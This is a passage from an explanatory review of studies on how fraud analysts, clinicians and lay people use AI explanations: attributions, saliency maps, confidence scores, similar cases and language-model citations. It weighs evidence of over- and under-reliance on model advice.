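The analysts behave the same way in both rows, but the attributions raise accuracy in the balanced sample and lower it at the real rate of fraud.

The other simplification was to count all errors equally. A merchant loses far more from some errors than from others, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost, which they call percent dollar regret (PDR):

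PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ) × v over blocked legitimate purchases + Σ α × v over approved frauds ] / [ Σ (1 + λ) × v over all legitimate purchases ]

Here v is the purchase value, and λ is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of v. The probability that a blocked customer abandons the purchase is β, the probability of losing the customer's future spending is δ, and the cost of approving a fraud, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud, is α.

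As an invented example, let α be 3, β 0.5, δ 0.1 and λ 2. Two analysts review the same ten purchases. The legitimate ones are worth $2,000 in total, and the possible revenue is $6,000. Each analyst makes one mistake, so both are 90% accurate. The first approves a fraudulent $20 order, which costs $60 and gives a PDR of 1%. The second blocks a legitimate $1,000 order, which costs $700 and gives a PDR of almost 12%.

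The new experiment also let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can in their real jobs. It used 500 transactions per condition, up from 200 or 300, and added one condition with random explanations and another with irrelevant ones. If a SHAP chart helps because it points to the important features, analysts should do better with it than with a random chart. If both help equally, the benefit comes from something else, such as spending longer on each case.

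With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three attribution methods added value. The contrast with the first experiment shows that a statistically significant gain can depend on an unrealistic mix of cases and a measure that the business doesn't use.

A study that finds no evidence of a benefit has not shown that there is none. At a fraud rate of 15%, 500 transactions contain about 75 frauds. If analysts catch around half of them, the difference in catch rate between two conditions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so an improvement of 10 points could easily go undetected. The dollar measure can be even noisier, because a few expensive purchases can dominate it. Three analysts are also too few to represent the profession, however many transactions they review.

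In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), participants made referral decisions for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They saw a model's recommendation alone, with the importance of each feature, or with a scorecard showing how points add up to the recommendation. Their average accuracy was 58%, 60% and 62%, respectively, with no significant differences. The model was right for four of the five patients in each condition, so always following it would have given 80% accuracy.

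These participants lost accuracy mainly because they rejected good advice, unlike the clinicians with the biased models, who accepted bad advice. Neither feature importance nor the scorecard clearly solved the problem. The study provides little evidence about over-reliance, though, because each condition had only one wrong recommendation and the result depends on how tempting it was to accept.

### The systematic review of 51 studies

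Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical image models. They found 51, of which 37 used attribution methods such as Grad-CAM and SHAP. Counting only studies that measured an outcome directly, they classified the results as follows:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
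| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including over-reliance | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 24 positive results for trust mean only that clinicians trusted the model more. Higher trust in a wrong prediction would also count as positive in this row, even though it would cause harm in practice.

The figure of 23 out of 34 for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because the baseline could be a model without explanations or no model at all. In the review's own example of a positive result, the neurosurgeons improved from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the predictions, and the maps added nothing significant. The table also counts studies regardless of effect size or number of participants. The studies' tasks and measures differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into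 one estimate.

Most of the studies were weak. Of the 51, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. The review rates 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk. (These add up to 52, so the review probably counted one study twice.) It automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, so the ratings partly reflect size. But small size is itself a weakness, because a result from five radiologists may depend mainly on which five took part.

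The better studies give less support for maps. Three of the low-risk studies, of neurosurgeons, emergency physicians and clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, tested whether maps changed diagnoses. None found a clear benefit, and in the breast cancer study the most detailed explanations did harm. Other low-risk studies reported that clinicians found heatmaps understandable and useful, but those ratings don't show whether the clinicians made better decisions.

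Only six studies directly measured safety, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. In one of the two with negative results, ten clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even though researchers had planted errors among its predictions. Both positive results came from displays that made clinicians compare alternatives, such as similar past cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. No study of saliency maps or other attributions had a positive result for safety.

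## Why experts misread the pictures, and which displays do better

A heatmap with a red spot over the upper right lung shows a radiologist where to look, but not what the model found there. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a basic weakness of saliency maps. The spot might cover a cloudy patch, the rib in front of it and a heart monitor wire. A radiologist who already suspects pneumonia will naturally assume that the model responded to the cloudy patch, and can't use the map to check.

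That assumption makes the map look like extra evidence. Suppose half of a model's positive calls are false, and the map covers something plausible in 90% of the correct calls and 85% of the false ones (the numbers are invented). After seeing a plausible map, the chance that the call is correct is:

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.51

The map should hardly change the radiologist's estimate, since the chance that the call was correct was 0.50 without it. But a radiologist who believes that only 20% of false calls come with a plausible map would put that chance at 0.82. On real chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues found that the maps for false alarms were about as concentrated on the chest as those for correct calls, so the lower chance is probably closer to the truth.

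### Feeling sure of the meaning

Experts often report that explanations help them understand a model. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated whether different explanations had increased their understanding, with positive numbers meaning agreement. The average rating was 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals (which show what change to the input would change the prediction) and 0.52 for rules. But a clinician who gives a high rating can still misunderstand what an attribution means. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which readers' comprehension varied across six types of output and did not match how well they thought they had understood.

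For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people about mock-up explanations for four tasks, such as estimating a house price or one's own risk of diabetes. The participants were lay people without technical knowledge of machine learning. All of them understood a chart of attributions intuitively, but some treated the attributions as causes. One participant saw that body weight had a larger attribution than exercise, and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The chart can't support that plan, because it shows only what contributed to the prediction. Physicians and fraud analysts may read the same charts differently from these lay participants.

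Curves for a single feature led to similar conclusions. One participant inferred from a steep curve that a little more exercise would greatly reduce their risk of diabetes. Without being prompted, a few participants noticed that such a curve leaves out the other features. For example, a small new house can cost more than a large old one.

Only a few participants correctly read a heatmap of two features. Technical training may not be enough, since all five machine-learning experts who tried FINCH struggled with its view of interactions. One of Jin and colleagues' participants wanted the software to show only the important pairs. Readers would then have far fewer heatmaps to read, but the selection would favour pairs that look striking by chance.

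### Maps too broad to use

In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) asked seven radiologists with one to nine years of experience to judge saliency maps from a model that diagnoses a group of muscle diseases. The model was right for about 95% of MRI scans. The radiologists marked the abnormal areas on five scans, then assessed the model's maps for the same scans.

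On average, only 30% of a map's attribution lay inside the area that a senior radiologist had outlined, with individual maps ranging from 6% to 80%. For the seven radiologists' own markings, the share was between 48% and 97%. None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas, and their comments included "very broad and generic". Five distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

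The study can't establish whether poor maps reduced radiologists' trust in an accurate model, because no radiologists rated the model without seeing the maps. The radiologists did have good reason to distrust the maps themselves. Blurring the highest-ranked areas first changed the model's output hardly more, on average, than blurring the lowest-ranked areas first.

Highlighted words got a similar reception from five medical experts in Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*. Each expert sorted 200 medical articles by study type. They saw a model's prediction and, in most conditions, highlights on the words it weighted most. The highlights' average rating peaked at around 3 out of 5, while the model's stated probability scored above 4. A bar under each word is the most precise way to show its weight, but the experts generally found bars less helpful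 than shading. These ratings measure perceived helpfulness, so they don't show which display led to more accurate sorting.

A developer can also replace a broad map with small boxes. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They worked unaided, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and then with up to 12 boxes around the regions that contributed most. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the software also drew boxes when it mistook a healthy eye for a diseased one. This design can separate the effect of the boxes from the effect of the prediction, but three of the six ophthalmologists had co-written the study.

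### When two methods disagree

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia. The alerts came from a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate up to eight hours ahead. For each patient, two methods each listed the three main factors behind the same prediction.

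For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method didn't list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much, as long as the alert was correct. They would examine the patient anyway, and a senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even if "the explanation's not that great". This attitude makes sense when the next step is the same whatever the reason for the alert, but it would make less sense for a fraud analyst, who may need the reason to decide whether to block a payment.

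Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to agreement between the tool and their own reasoning. One doctor preferred a method because its explanation "fits with my ground truth". Clinicians who choose this way favour the explanation that matches what they already believe, which may not be the more faithful one. If the model and the clinician make the same mistake, the explanation will seem especially good.

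Rahman and colleagues showed clinicians only correct predictions, and the clinicians knew what had happened to the patients. On a ward, they would have to judge the alert and its explanation before knowing the outcome. Interviews also record what people expect to do, which can differ from what they do under pressure.

### Confidence scores

Six of the clinicians in those interviews wanted the tool to show how certain its output was or where it might be biased. A confidence score is simpler than a saliency map, and on chest X-rays it was a better indicator of errors, though still a weak one.

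Rezaeian and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a model's confidence scores with 28 health professionals on breast cancer cases. High scores made them trust the model more but led them to over-rely on it, which reduced their accuracy. With low scores, they trusted and agreed with the model less and took longer to make a diagnosis.

The clinicians therefore responded to the scores, but responding to confidence scores helps only if they reflect how often the model is right. Suppose clinicians are right in 80% of a group of cases and the model in 70%. If the display shows 95% confidence for these cases and the clinicians always follow the model, their accuracy falls to 70%. Before showing a score of 95%, a hospital should check how often predictions with that score are right for its own patients.

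Adding more explanation to a prediction isn't a reliable solution either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, an experiment by the same group, clinicians' trust and diagnoses did not always improve when they received more explanation.

### Similar past cases

A display of similar cases lets an expert compare the patient with others whose outcomes are known. Nicolson and colleagues tested such a display with nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Their model compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images, and the display marked the matching parts with boxes and heatmaps.

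The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages, with at least a day between stages. They normally estimate age by measuring the head, so they were experts in ultrasound but had no training in judging age by eye.

| | Image alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Clinician's estimate within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
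| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimate reduced the error substantially. The similar cases reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Some of this further reduction may have come from practice, because the order of the stages was fixed. The clinicians' trust in the model did not change significantly.

The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. Nicolson and colleagues count a case as under-reliance if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate, but the clinician didn't move towards it. Over-reliance means moving towards a model estimate that was further from the truth. When the display included similar cases, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

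Some clinicians couldn't see why the model treated the cases as similar. One asked why some of the cases came from completely different stages of pregnancy. This may be because the developers had allowed the same image part to count as evidence for several gestational ages. Such a match can help the model estimate age but still look like a mistake to a clinician.

Oncologists had the same difficulty in *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*. Most found a predicted risk of relapse insufficient on its own, and example patients helped them see what supported it. But some doubted the prediction for a complex case because the example patient had very different clinical features. Such doubt would be useful if it were stronger for wrong predictions, but an unfamiliar notion of similarity could make oncologists doubt correct predictions just as much.

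Similar cases aren't clearly easier to understand than attributions either. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated their understanding at 4.82 with examples, 4.97 with feature contributions, and 5.20 with the Centor score, an established clinical checklist. Examples were rated significantly lower than the Centor score, but the AI system's displays did not differ significantly from one another.

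Lay participants in Jin and colleagues' study understood the idea of a similar case at once, but became confused when the cases had different outcomes. Yet mixed outcomes can be informative. A reader who sees that three of five similar patients had a disease has good reason to be unsure.

### Who gains and who loses

Clinicians in the ultrasound study improved by 1.4 days on average, but individual results varied widely. When similar cases accompanied the estimate, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. The changes in error ranged from a decrease of 7.1 days to an increase of 4.6 days.

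Some of this variation is probably chance. If a clinician's errors vary by about 15 days from image to image, the average over 65 images has a standard error of 1.9 days. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.6 days, or less if the same images appear in both stages. Four of the ten changes were smaller than 2 days and may be due to chance. The changes of 7 days are harder to attribute to chance.

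An explanation can change a clinician's accuracy by changing how much they follow the model. One clinician went from agreeing with the model on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. The other clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. Following the model helped here because it was so accurate. With a poor model, the same reactions could have had the opposite effects.

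Persuasion doesn't explain every case, though. A third clinician also improved by 7.1 days but agreed with the model on only 29% of images before and 37% after.

Nicolson and colleagues found no evidence that age, experience or attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. In the breast cancer experiment with different levels of explanation, clinicians' measured trust and performance also did not depend on their gender, age or experience.

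After the ultrasound study, the clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, with a correlation of 0.74. Other evidence conflicts with this. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study preferred text explanations, even though these made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Nicolson and colleagues cite a prescribing study in which participants' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how much the explanations influenced their decisions. Hospitals should therefore measure clinicians' accuracy with and without a display instead of relying on a satisfaction survey.

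### Counterfactual images, named concepts and opposing arguments

A counterfactual image shows how an X-ray would have to change for the model to change its answer. If the pneumonia score falls when software removes the cloudy patch and leaves the rib alone, the radiologist learns both what mattered and where it was. But Nicolson and colleagues warn that there is little guarantee these generated images will be plausible or clinically meaningful. The software might also change the heart's outline, and the radiologist would again have to guess which change mattered.

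Readers can also misread counterfactuals. Some lay participants in Jin and colleagues' study mistook the highlighted differences between two examples for a list of important features. An attribution shows which features contributed to the current prediction, whereas a counterfactual shows what would have to change to get a different one.

Explanations based on named concepts would identify what the model's prediction depended on, such as fluid around the lung, which a heatmap doesn't do. However, developers typically have to choose the concepts and label examples of them beforehand. If the model relies on a hospital's marker and markers aren't among the concepts, the explanation can't reveal this. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with dog photographs, an explanation that tested for a striped pattern made people more doubtful of a faulty model than saliency maps did. But the researchers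 already knew about the stripe, so they had done most of the work of finding the shortcut beforehand.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and measured outcomes in several studies, while attributions more often improved only opinions. Most of the studies were weak, but their results are a reason to test these alternatives to attributions. The review's only two positive results for safety came from displays of similar cases or of arguments for and against a diagnosis. Two results are too few to show which display works better, or whether either would work with another disease.

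### Citations and a slower procedure

Citations under a language model's answer, like a heatmap beside an X-ray, are supposed to let the expert check the advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such citations with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used with its answer.

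Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Based on the published counts, copying CORA's answer every time would have given 87.5%.

The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

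| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician gave up a correct answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who thought a passage supported CORA's answer were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Their judgement of the passages was somewhat informative, since in these disagreements CORA was right 84% of the time when they found support and 67% when they found none. But CORA was still right most of the time when they found no support, so the physicians lost many correct answers by rejecting advice that seemed unsupported.

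These figures don't prove that citations caused physicians to accept the advice, because the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations and no group saw CORA's answers without them. A physician who already found an answer convincing might have been more willing to call a passage supportive and to change their mind. The most worrying figure, 15 of 23, is also imprecise because it rests on so few decisions. Chanda and colleagues cite other research in which even randomly chosen citations increased trust in a language model's answers, but its participants were not experts.

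The procedure also slowed physicians down, since they had to commit to an answer and assess every passage before they could change it. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such requirements, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance. Chanda and colleagues had no group that skipped these steps, so the physicians might have accepted even more wrong answers without them. But they still accepted wrong answers with the steps in place. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would make the answer correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing, even when the task was to look for it.
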